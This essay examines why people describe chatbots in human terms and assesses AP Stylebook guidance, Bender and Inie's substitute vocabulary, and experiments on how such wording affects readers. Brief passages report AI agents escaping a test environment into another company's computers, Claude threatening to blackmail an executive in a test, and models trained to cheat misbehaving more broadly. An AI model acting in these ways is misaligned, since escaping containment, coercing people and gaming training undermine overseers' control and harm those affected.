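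Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, point out that Clark and Fischer make two different claims, that robots are depictions and that people think of them as depictions. The first is a matter for philosophers, but the second needs evidence about people. A robot could depict a character, as a waxwork does, and a visitor could still mistake it for the real thing.

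Another objection is that people plead with cars that won't start, and a car doesn't depict anyone. Clark and Fischer reply that pleading with a car isn't a social interaction, because the car and the driver don't communicate. A chatbot answers, so their account could apply to conversations with one. The account is less convincing for news reports. A user who types "are you angry with me?" may be playing along, but a reporter who writes that a council's chatbot "knew about the bank holiday" is giving readers information about the council's software.

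Even if most users are only pretending that a chatbot has a mind, they may still be harmed. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the make-believe account offers insights, but argues that it does not resolve worries about harms such as emotional dependency and exploitation.

### Figures of speech

People can say that a car needs gas without imagining the car as a character. In an essay on the Blog of the APA (2024), published by the American Philosophical Association, a writer describes swearing at broken appliances as though they were malicious. The writer thinks such talk may change how people behave towards a machine, but much less than literally believing it to be malicious would.

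Clark and Fischer use a similar argument against studies that ask people to rate the minds of objects. They think that participants who rated Pillow Mate as having some "free will" must have understood the term as a metaphor, and would have said no if the researchers had asked whether the pillow "really or actually or literally" had any. They compare this to Romeo calling Juliet the sun without believing it literally. Their explanation is plausible for a pillow but less obviously right for a chatbot, which can explain a joke.

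*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that a statement attributing a mental state to an LLM should be read literally unless another reading is more plausible. A more plausible reading is easy to find for the car, but harder for "ChatGPT knows French". Saying that ChatGPT produces correct French sentences leaves out that it also translates, corrects a learner's grammar and explains why a pun works. A paraphrase that covered all of this would describe much of what people mean when they say that someone knows French.

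If human terms are only figures of speech, people should be able to drop them easily, without feeling they have conceded anything. They should also use these terms as readily for cars and printers as for chatbots, and whether a person is lonely should make no difference.

### A robot that interviewed people about their health

In 2008 researchers tested whether people describe a particular robot differently from robots in general. Participants saw a photograph of an interviewer, either a robot or a human, and read transcripts of a health interview it had conducted. The interviewer was polite for half of the participants and impolite for the rest. They summarized the interview in their own words and marked adjectives describing the interviewer as true or false. Later they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings.

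Participants in one study anthropomorphized a robot substantially in their summaries and choice of adjectives, but only minimally in the survey. A person shows the same pattern when they say that chatbots have no minds but describe the one they used last night as confused.

Part of the gap may come from the questions. A machine without feelings can still produce rude sentences, so a participant who called the robot rude and then denied that robots have feelings did not necessarily contradict herself. The experiment doesn't show why the summaries and survey answers differed. Participants could have used human terms out of habit in the summaries, then had time to reflect during the survey. They could just as well have been describing a character in the summaries and a machine in the survey, or using "rude" as shorthand.

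In the later survey, people who had read about the robot interviewer tended to attribute more moods and feelings to robots than people who had read about the human interviewer. This result is harder to explain if "the robot was rude" is only a figure of speech, since there would then be no obvious reason for opinions about robots in general to shift. The researchers suggested that people's general views of robots would become more anthropomorphic as they dealt with robots more often.

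More recent work confirms that the inconsistency is common but does not establish its cause. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a systematic review found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems, even though they acknowledge that the systems have none. They do so most reliably when a system produces language and responds to what they say, as chatbots do.

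### What people tell surveys about ChatGPT's mind

All five explanations apply to people who deny that a chatbot has a mind, but many people don't firmly deny it. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67% allowed that it might, and 33% attributed no conscious experience to it.

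The 67% figure includes everyone who saw even a possibility that ChatGPT has experiences. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 100, so someone who answered 10 was mostly doubtful but still counted among the two-thirds. Colombatto went further when she told the University of Waterloo, her employer, that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". The survey better supports the conclusion that only a third of people are sure ChatGPT experiences nothing.

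*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* asked 1,736 people in Poland the question on the same 1-to-100 scale, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. The similar result makes it less likely that the American figure was a fluke of a small sample, but both figures depend on the same generous way of counting.

People distinguish sharply between thinking and feeling. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults, and its capacity for experience below that of everything except robots. A person with these views can consistently write that ChatGPT "knows" something and that it feels nothing. They would contradict themselves only if they also made the usual claim that a program cannot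 think. Nguyen and Wischnewski's news counts show a similar pattern, with some mental wording but no wording about experience.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. This resembles the shift among people who read about the robot interviewer, and conversation may gradually weaken people's general denial that such systems have minds. Alternatively, people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy it more and so use it more often.

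### Does anyone mean "knows" literally?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people mean "knows" or "understands" literally when they say it of an LLM. The closest studies use ratings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), which is mainly about advice-taking, participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, including "knowing", "reasoning", "guilt" and "hope". A participant who rates it 80 out of 100 for knowing might mean that it knows things as a person does, or only that its answers are usually right.

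Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, describes ten attitudes people might have when they say "ChatGPT is conscious". They range from saying it without believing it, through make-believe, to sincere belief and delusion. Survey respondents may say what they think the researcher expects, and a member of an online fan community may say it to show loyalty. Others may treat a chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without judging that it is. Peters argues that survey researchers have tended to take such statements at face value, and that studies of the question have relied entirely on self-reports. A person could sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one.

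Peters also gives a commercial reason for inconsistency that none of the five explanations quite covers. The company behind Replika markets its companion chatbot as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but states on a help page that Replika is not a sentient being. Peters calls this strategic pretence. The warm words attract customers, and the company can point to the denial if anyone objects. Unlike the person who cries at a film, the company has a reason to hope that its audience will believe the fiction.

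A better test would be to ask what people infer from their own words. Suppose a clerk says the Millbrook chatbot "knows" the recycling schedule. Researchers could ask whether she expects it to notice when a resident quotes a date that conflicts with the schedule, or to give the same answer tomorrow. If she expects only correct dates, "knows" was probably shorthand for having the data. If she expects it to notice the conflict, she is using the word more as she would for a colleague. Asking her whether it "literally" knows would reveal less, because people may say no just to avoid looking foolish.

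People who use human terms for a chatbot may sometimes be right to mean them literally. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) classes both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as errors. It says that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited areas, such as generalizing systematically and reasoning in several steps, but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that would support human-like, experiential understanding. Saying that a chatbot "understands" a contract may therefore be a true claim about what it can do, but the same word applied to grief may imply more understanding than it has.

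### Which inconsistencies are mistakes?

Each explanation suits some kinds of inconsistency better than others, and each has its own standard for calling one a mistake.

| Explanation | What it explains best | What counts as a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A reporter on deadline breaks a house rule; a user denies that a chatbot has a mind, then thanks or insults it | The human wording, if the speaker would withdraw it on reflection |
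| Motive | A person denies that chatbots have minds but sees one in last night's conversation | Wording that reflects the speaker's needs and not the machine's abilities |
| Usefulness | An article denies that a chatbot thinks, then reports what it "thought" | Wording that gives no prediction or a wrong one; on Dennett's view, possibly the denial |
| Pretence | A user calls a companion "just code" and also "he" | Treating a fact about the character as a fact about the program |
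| Figure of speech | An article that denies thought uses "knows" as shorthand; a newsroom prints a verb that it bans | Wording that has no plain paraphrase with the same point |

When reporters write that a chatbot "knows" or "thought" something, the most plausible explanations are that they are speaking figuratively or that the verb is useful, since it is often shorter than the alternative. For people with AI companions, pretence and the desire for company are more plausible. A newsroom may have good reasons to ban "knew", but a reporter who uses it as harmless shorthand has not shown that she believes anything false about chatbots.

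Blaming a chatbot is harder to excuse. When the Millbrook resident says the chatbot "lied to me and it ought to be ashamed", she may be venting out of habit. If she means it, she can't defend her words as useful, because expecting the chatbot to feel shame won't help her predict its next answer. She can't defend them as pretence either, since the wrong recycling date came from the council's software and not from a character in a story.

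The *Wall Street Journal*'s use of "admitted" is flawed for a different reason. ChatGPT's character did confess within the fiction of a conversation, but the notification presented the confession as news about the product itself.

Olson's word "deceived" meets few of these standards. It would mislead a reader about what the agents were trying to do, and a plain paraphrase, such as "did things their overseers did not know about", would lose the accusation. The most charitable explanation is that Olson used the word out of habit.

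## What do newsroom rules require, and are they right?

People often use human terms for AI out of habit, as Olson did while warning against it, and a reporter on deadline has little time to notice. News organizations try to control such habits with rules. The best-known rule on AI, from the Associated Press (AP), tells reporters not to give AI systems human characteristics. AP is an American news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow. It repeated the advice in September 2026, and the reason it gave, that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", started a public argument.

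AP's rule against using words like "understand" and "feel" for AI systems holds up well, especially for "feel". Its stated reason, a flat denial that AI systems think or understand, is much harder to defend for the best current ones. But an editor may have good grounds for keeping "understand" out of news stories even if some AI systems do understand things.

### The Associated Press's guidance

AP already had a version of the rule by June 2023. According to PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for ChatGPT, “Woke” and More* (2023), AP's entry on ChatGPT tells writers to avoid attributing human characteristics to such tools because they "do not have thoughts or feelings" but can give the impression that they do. That August, AP added guidance on AI in general. Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, announced that writers should also avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and remember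 that the people who build them have their own biases and aims.

The August guidance also covers what a story should contain, a part that has attracted much less argument. Reporters should aim to show how a system works, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. They should not quote a company's representatives on the power of its technology without checking the claim. A reporter could obey the ban on human terms and ignore all of this. For example, "The chatbot's output contained 40 wrong dates" avoids human terms, but readers don't learn who supplied the chatbot or whether anyone tested it.

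Mignon Fogarty, who gives writing advice as Grammar Girl, illustrated the rule in a webinar described in PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*. She said writers shouldn't give an AI tool a human name or write that it is "actually excited to help you". The first piece of advice is harder for reporters to follow, because Anthropic has already named its chatbot Claude.

AP does let writers describe AI systems as acting. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) summarizes the new entry on "AI agent" in the stylebook's 2026 edition. The entry describes agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises writers to explain what the particular agent is for. So the rule appears to forbid wording that attributes mental states or experiences to AI while tolerating wording that attributes actions to it, which is roughly the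 pattern Nguyen and Wischnewski found in the news.

AP posted its reminder on X on 23 September 2026. The post, quoted in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026), defines anthropomorphizing as giving human qualities to anything that isn't human, including animals and objects. Including animals is awkward, because a dog that whines at the door wants to go out, and a reporter who writes that hasn't given the dog a human trait. Since wanting and feeling aren't exclusive to people, a writer who attributes them to a machine may well be wrong, but the fact that the machine isn't human is not enough to show it.

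No other large newsroom seems to have published a rule this explicit. Some editors follow a milder practice, according to a glossary from CIEP (2025), a British institute for editors and proofreaders. They write "AI system" instead of "AI" when they mean a particular program, partly to avoid suggesting that it has human characteristics.

### The dispute over "hallucinate"

AP doesn't apply its rule to every word that could break it. In its 2023 announcement, AP wrote that machine learning models "learn to find patterns", although a specialist would read "learn" as a technical term. NPR ran an AP story about the Hugging Face break-in under a headline containing "gone rogue".

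The most disputed exception is "hallucinate", which in writing about AI means to produce false information that looks like a real answer. In August 2026 a Bluesky user asked AP to ban the word as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP did not seem ready to change its position but was open to revisiting it. A month later AP told reporters that AI systems don't think or feel. Taken literally, hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, which requires at least as much of a mind as thinking does.

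AP's August 2023 announcement describes the problem without the word "hallucinate", referring instead to the models' "tendency to generate inaccurate responses to queries". Poynter (2023), which covered AP's separate rules on its own use of AI that week, wrote of the technology's tendency to "hallucinate".

Critics of the word "hallucinate" have two complaints. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* argues that the metaphor makes people picture a human-like mind that has lost touch with reality, and that it presents a predictable technical failure as a charming quirk, which takes pressure off the developers. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, a guide to replacing terms used in computing, makes the second complaint too, and points out that people who build software normally call its failures bugs.

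The replacements vary in quality. United Nations University suggests "model confabulation", but doctors use "confabulation" for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections, so the term still describes a human symptom. The Inclusive Naming Initiative suggests "false positive", but that means a test has detected something that is absent, which doesn't describe most invented answers. Its suggestion of "factual error" is better, but that term would also cover a misspelled name, and it doesn't convey that a chatbot can invent a whole court case with a judge and a date.

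A reporter can usually avoid choosing among these terms by describing what happened. "The chatbot's answer cited a court case that does not exist" is longer than "the chatbot hallucinated", but it is clearer and doesn't raise the question of whether the chatbot has a mind. "Hallucinated" is harder to replace in a story about how often such failures happen, because the reporter needs a short name for all of them. "Invented answers" would work for many readers, though some critics would object to "invented" as well.

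### Bender and Inie's substitute vocabulary

The strictest proposals come from the linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen. In February 2026, they and P. Zukerman published a paper in the journal *First Monday* that sorts human-like wording about AI into eight categories. Glessmer (2026) summarizes the paper in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. In June, Bender and Inie (2026) turned the categories into practical advice in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*.

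| Category | Example | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer (something that thinks) | "artificial intelligence" | "probabilistic automation" |
| Products of cognition | "the model shows bias" | "the model reflects bias" |
| Emotion | "ChatGPT struggles" | None |
| Communication | "answer" | "output" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
| Human roles | "tutor" | A description of what the system does |
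| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphors | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

They offer no substitute for emotional wording because they think the only accurate thing to say about a computer's emotions is that it has none. They also find emotion in words that most writers wouldn't consider emotional. In their view, writing that you had to "coax" an answer out of ChatGPT describes it as having moods.

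Bender and Inie go well beyond AP's rule. AP's own entry on ChatGPT mentions asking it to "answer a question", and they would replace both "ask" and "answer".

In January, Bender and Inie (2026) argued in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that human terms oversell systems, encourage misplaced trust, and hide the people who build and use them. They cite research in which people associated more competence with "artificial intelligence" than with labels like "decision support systems" or "machine learning". The *First Monday* paper also describes a spillover effect, in which people see that a chatbot writes well and conclude that it can give good health advice.

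Others have applied the argument to law. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that the terms policymakers use can shape legal definitions and duties, even when the terms never appear in a statute. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that such wording lets large technology companies control the debate over regulation. A careless verb probably matters more in a bill than in a news story, because courts may apply the resulting law for decades.

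Bender and Inie also cite a 2025 finding that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. They think better language would teach the public more and so help people choose. But the finding is about knowledge, and a reader who sees "output" where she used to see "answer" hasn't necessarily learned anything about how the system works.

Some of the substitutes improve a sentence. Bender and Inie criticize the phrase "AI systems need more and more power every year". A reporter who instead writes "companies use more power every year to run AI systems" names the people who make the decision. Their advice to write what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at" also encourages writers to mention a use and a user. That advice doesn't always work, because "chatbots are good at flattery" is a useful warning that would sound like a recommendation if "at" were changed to "for".

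Bender and Inie's version, "The students used ChatGPT," drops the claim in "ChatGPT assisted students" that the program helped. Students can use a chatbot for a whole term and learn nothing from it. If a reporter has evidence of a benefit, "students who used ChatGPT scored higher on the test" is better than either version. Without such evidence, only Bender and Inie's version is honest.

Other substitutes are less accurate than the words they replace. "Undesirable output", their term for a hallucination, would also fit a correct answer that is rude. They defend the term by saying that a model produces all its text probabilistically, so good and bad outputs differ only for the people who interpret them. That doesn't follow, because weather forecasts are probabilistic too, and one can still be much better grounded than another. "Data is used in setting model weights" removes the metaphor of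 eating but names no person, even though the two writers want the people put back. "Engineers used the data to set the model's weights" would follow their own advice better.

They jokingly suggest replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly because the acronym is unpleasant. They invite better ideas. A newspaper that adopted this term would be telling readers what to think of the product. AP's instruction to explain what a particular agent does seems much more useful.

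Bender and Inie admit that some of their phrases are clunky and longer than the ones they replace. They see the extra effort as partly a benefit because it makes writers stop and consider what a system does. That may be true for someone writing a research paper, but a headline writer with room for eight words will probably go back to "AI".

### Should a stylebook settle what AI is?

Landymore quotes three AI company employees who objected to AP's September post. Their employers benefit when the public thinks highly of AI systems, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't refute them. According to Landymore's headline, AP clarified that AIs don't have feelings, but none of the three remarks claims that they do. The dispute was mostly about whether AIs think and understand, and about how sure AP sounded.

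Alan Rozenshtein, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should be making "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". I think he is right about the sentence but that the rule is still sound. Stylebooks often choose words on disputed subjects without deciding the dispute. AP, for example, tells reporters to write "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights" in place of "pro-life" and "pro-choice". For AI, it could have written "do not state as fact that an AI system feels or wants something". News copy would have read much the same, and the wording would have avoided Rozenshtein's objection.

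Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed to an AP film review in which Optimus Prime, the *Transformers* robot, mourns and loves. He asked, in effect, why readers need protection from "the computer understands". "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment", he wrote, and a style guide should allow for the difference between using a word and believing it literally applies.

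His general point is good, but Optimus Prime is a poor example of it. The robot does mourn within the story, and readers of the review know the story is invented. A report on a council's chatbot is about a real product, and the reader may not know how literally to take "understands". A better example for Shevlin would be a business reporter who writes that "markets fear a rise in interest rates". That statement is about the real world, yet no editor worries that readers will think a market has feelings. The worry is more reasonable with chatbots, since two-thirds of the Americans Colombatto and Fleming surveyed allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences.

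Weatherby (2026) agrees with Shevlin about ordinary speech, despite the title of his *New York Times* essay, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*. He says that his dog loves him, and he might ask Claude "can you make a workout plan for me?" without thinking that Claude is alive. He objects to researchers using human terms more ambitiously, as when Anthropic's staff compared their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to live up to it. They thought that a model that learns to cheat in one area takes on the identity of a wrongdoer and then misbehaves more widely.

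Weatherby thinks such comparisons feed public panic and bad policy. But the comparison with Edmund also contains a prediction that training a model to cheat on one kind of task will make it behave worse on others. Researchers can test that without deciding whether a model has an identity. If the prediction holds, a newspaper should report it, and could do so without mentioning Edmund.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the boldest objection. He wrote that AIs "*clearly* think and understand" and that the desire to avoid anthropomorphic language had "become a pathology". He argued that any definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes something that can resolve Millennium Problems on its own. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Ball was referring to a solution that OpenAI had announced, which was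 still in dispute at the time.

### Too much alarm or too little?

The two camps also worry about opposite mistakes readers might make. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, Davis (2026) argues that attributing human intentions, motives and emotions to machines can make them seem more threatening than they are. After the Hugging Face break-in, Shevlin raised the concern that readers who think of AI systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive than they are.

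Both could be right about different words. "Rogue" suggests a loyal servant who turned on its master, and nobody knows whether that describes OpenAI's agents. "Tool" is plainly wrong for agents that worked for days without supervision, because it suggests something that stays idle until a person picks it up.

Anika Collier Navaroli discussed the word "rogue" in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), after a reader asked what to do about AP's warning. She described a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier vacation that the password required only a last name and room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The child was good at spotting patterns and had "a ton of motivation", and Navaroli has been summing up AI companies' recent safety failures the same way.

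Her example does make the dramatic vocabulary look silly, but it also compares AI agents to a motivated child, in a column that advises against describing AI as humanlike. I think the comparison helps readers because of the human part. A parent who knows that a child remembers passwords and badly wants to play *Roblox* will expect the child to get online in the next hotel too.

Navaroli advises consulting experts and repeats AP's instruction to "explain what a system does, how well it performs" and who built it. A reporter who followed this advice in a story about the break-in would have to say that the agents got out of a test environment and into another company's computers. Readers who knew this could judge the danger fairly well whether or not the story used the word "rogue".

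### Think, understand, want and feel

AP put "think," "understand," "feel" and "want" in one sentence, but using them of a system can mean claiming different things. Saying that it thinks or understands can be a claim about what it is able to do, while saying that it feels is a claim about experience. Saying that it wants something can be either, since "want" may refer to a goal or a craving.

If "understanding" means an ability, a program understands a contract when it can answer new questions about it, explain what a clause does and notice when two clauses conflict. A reporter can check this, or ask a lawyer to. Some LLMs can do these things with many contracts, so AP's statement that AI systems do not understand is false in this sense.

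AP's statement also covers many different systems. Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because people apply it to software as different as transcription tools, chess programs and predictors of protein shapes. This objection counts equally against AP's sentence and Ball's remark that AIs clearly think. One system's success on a famous mathematical problem is little evidence of whether Millbrook council's chatbot understands a question about recycling. Writers would be more accurate if they named the system and the task.

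Ball's argument is strongest when "think" refers to an ability, roughly that of working through a problem to a conclusion nobody supplied. Bender and Inie had already rejected this kind of argument in January, writing that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. They have a point, since a pocket calculator is better than any person at long division and nobody says it thinks. But the calculator follows a procedure that an engineer gave it for that task, and no engineer could supply one for a famous unsolved problem, because nobody has one.

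Bender and Inie can still say that the model doesn't think, but only if they define thinking so that no performance would be enough to qualify. One such definition requires thinking to be conscious, and Ball's evidence doesn't count against it. But readers will probably take "AI systems do not think" as information about what the systems can do, and so expect too little of them.

There is no comparable test for "feel". *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the dispute for the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that there is no accepted criterion for whether a model is conscious. So AP's denial goes further than the evidence here too, though it may be true. But the ordinary standard that reporters don't print what they can't verify is enough to justify the rule against writing that a chatbot felt something. The chatbot's own words are weak verification,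 since it learned to write from people. By the same standard, a reporter shouldn't state in her own voice that a chatbot feels nothing.

"Want" is acceptable when a system keeps working toward a result and changes its method when blocked, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. But "want" can also suggest a craving, so "was trying to" is usually safer. Bender and Inie would replace "goal" with "success condition", but developers set success conditions, and no one at OpenAI set one for leaving notes to other agents.

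### One sentence, three rewrites

Neutral substitutes are often less neutral than they look. Darth Sahara contrasts "the system understands the task" with "the system correctly interprets the request and produces a result", but interpreting a request correctly is very close to understanding it. Freire and colleagues pass on Melanie Mitchell's substitute for "the AI system knows the answer", which is "the AI system's output contains that answer". This avoids implying a mind, but it would also be true of a lucky guess. People who say that a system "knows" the answer normally mean that it would get the question right again.

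This invented sentence about Millbrook's chatbot uses all four of AP's verbs: "The council's chatbot understood the question and wanted to help, but it thought the bank holiday was a Friday, and it felt terrible about the mix-up."

| Approach | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Human terms for abilities only | The council's chatbot understood the question but thought the bank holiday was a Friday. It later apologized. |
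| AP's rule | The council's chatbot gave a relevant answer with the wrong date, because it treated the bank holiday as a Friday. Its next message contained an apology. |
| Bender and Inie's substitutes | A resident typed a question into the council's conversation simulator. The output was on the right subject but contained the wrong date. Later output contained an apology. |

All three versions leave out "felt terrible" and "wanted to help". Cutting "felt terrible" removes nothing that the reporter knew. If the chatbot's purpose matters, she can write that the council set it up to help residents, which also tells readers about the council's decision.

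"Thought" is useful because it gives readers the cause of the error, and so shows them which other dates to distrust. "Treated" gives them the same information and follows AP's rule, but takes a few more words. The third version leaves the cause out. A writer could restore it by adding "because its data listed the holiday as a Friday", but that is a more specific claim and might be false, since a chatbot can have the right date in its data and still produce the wrong one. The third version does at least include the resident, although she isn't the one who needs to explain the mistake. AP's 2023 guidance would have the reporter say who supplied the chatbot and whether the council had tested it, but these details are missing from all three versions.

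Writers can also follow AP's rule in a harder case with little loss of meaning. "The agents wanted the answers to the tests" can become "the agents were looking for the answers to the tests", and a reader of either sentence would expect the agents to try another way if the first failed. But a reader who has accepted AP's statement that such systems want nothing and understand nothing might not expect that.

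## Does human-like description change readers' trust and opinions?

Editors who ban "the chatbot knew" generally assume that such wording affects what readers believe about AI, and Bender and Inie argue that it encourages misplaced trust. Experiments so far give this argument little support. When researchers gave people matching texts with and without human-like wording, the wording made little difference to readers' opinions or trust. Descriptions that also made a claim about the system, such as that it was caring or highly skilled, did affect people. But most of these experiments took less than an hour, so the effect of years of headlines remains an open question.

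### The same articles in two versions

Hou and colleagues ran the most thorough test, analyzing answers from 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Each person filled in a survey about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and filled in a second survey. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

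Four of the five groups read neutral explainers, two about LLMs and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each subject, the researchers edited the articles into one version that described the systems in human-like terms and one that used plain terms, and tried to keep the content the same. One LLM group read that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

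The fifth group read articles about the dangers of AI that the researchers had not rewritten. One was a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who left Google so he could warn about AI. Another was Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The researchers included this group to test whether a single reading session could change anyone's opinion at all.

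The surveys produced 13 measures of opinion. They covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will match or replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. None of the questions was directly about trust in AI. The closest was whether respondents would rather have an AI system than a human doctor manage their treatment in 10 to 20 years.

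Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favor of no effect, for example, means the answers were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made some. In their appendix, they classify factors below 3 as inconclusive, those between 3 and 10 as moderate evidence, and those above 10 as strong evidence.

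The table gives the factors in favor of no effect. A number below 1 leans the other way, towards an effect of the wording.

| Opinion | LLM texts | Recommendation texts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| Developer's or deployer's responsibility | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI system's responsibility | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
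| AI will be as good as doctors | 2.05 | 2.19 | 4.93 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.72 | 3.09 | 6.19 |
| AI will be as good as teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | 3.68 | 5.99 | 5.87 |
| AI will replace experts | 4.35 | 2.87 | 4.90 |
| AI can replace human company | 2.44 | 3.63 | 3.82 |
| The six items above, averaged | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 |
| Safety testing works | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
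| AI is good for society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

With the two subjects combined, 12 of the 13 results favored no effect and one was inconclusive. The results for the LLM texts alone were less clear, partly because fewer people read those texts. Seven results favored no effect, five were inconclusive, and one leaned weakly towards an effect.

Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who thought AI would be at least as good as human teachers rose from 30% to 34% after they read the human-like text, and hardly changed after the plain one. The Bayes factor in favor of an effect was only 1.6, which is inconclusive by the paper's thresholds. An ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.052, just missing the usual 0.05 cutoff. With 13 outcomes tested, one near miss is about what chance would produce.

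The danger articles, by contrast, clearly made readers more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor for a change of 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 36.87). Opinions about AI can therefore change in a short time, so the other groups' opinions didn't stay the same merely because such change is impossible.

Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may be more sensitive to what a text says than to how it is worded. This is probably right, but the danger articles don't isolate the effect of content. The researchers left these articles unedited, so the articles combined alarming claims with human-like language, as any account of a model threatening blackmail is likely to do. Perhaps human-like wording matters only when the story is frightening. A version of the danger articles without the human-like language would have tested this.

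### How small an effect could the study have missed?

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers would expect if one exists. For the questions with five possible answers, Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect would probably be no bigger than half a point in either direction. The danger articles lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points. The study was therefore well suited to testing whether changing verbs has as large an effect as reading those articles, but few critics of human-like wording would have claimed an effect that large.

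The study was less suited to ruling out a much smaller effect. When Hou and colleagues halved the effect they expected, only two of the seven results for LLMs and three of the ten for recommendation systems still counted as moderate evidence for no effect. They describe their results as generally consistent under such changes, which is fair in that no result became good evidence for an effect. The combined Bayes factors are mostly larger, so many of them would probably still count as moderate evidence for no effect after the same change.

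Some of the before-and-after changes are also hard to interpret because the two surveys used different questions. On whether humans might lose control of AI, the first survey included the mild claim that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim that humans may one day be unable to turn them off. All four groups who read explainers agreed less with the second set of claims, but they probably would have done so whatever they had read in between.

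This problem doesn't affect the comparison between human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions. It does affect the group that read about dangers, because Hou and colleagues compared its answers only with its own earlier ones. They found no clear change in that group's worry about losing control, since its agreement fell by only 0.14 points. But agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups, and compared with them, the people who read about dangers seem to have become more worried.

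### Did readers pick up the wording?

Human-like wording could spread even if it doesn't change opinions, because people may copy the language they read. To test this, Hou and colleagues asked participants to describe, in a few sentences, a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, both before and after the reading. An LLM then counted the human-like phrases in the descriptions. In a manual check of 100 descriptions, 94% of the phrases the LLM flagged were human-like, and it caught 92% of the phrases a person would have marked.

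For the LLM texts, there was strong evidence (a factor of 17.96) that the human-like version did not make people's own writing more human-like than the plain version did. The results for recommendation systems and for the two combined were inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues also report "strong evidence" of more human-like phrases after the danger articles, but the factor was 2.671, which is inconclusive by the thresholds in their appendix. In the next paragraph they call a slightly larger factor, 2.893, weak evidence. The pictures before and after the reading were also different, so the second picture could explain any increase within a single group. The claim that frightening articles make people write about AI in more human terms is plausible, but this study doesn't establish it.

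### Whom did readers blame?

Hou and colleagues used their responsibility rankings to test the complaint that human-like wording shifts blame from companies to their products. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility in six short scenarios before reading the articles and in six others afterwards. In one scenario, a student copies a wrong answer from an AI system into their math homework. In another, a business sends a customer a report with serious mistakes written by AI, and the customer loses a lot of money.

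On average, people in every group blamed the user most and the AI system least, both before and after reading. The human-like articles did not detectably change the ranking of any of the three. This is moderate evidence against the idea that reading that AI "thinks" leads people to blame it when something goes wrong.

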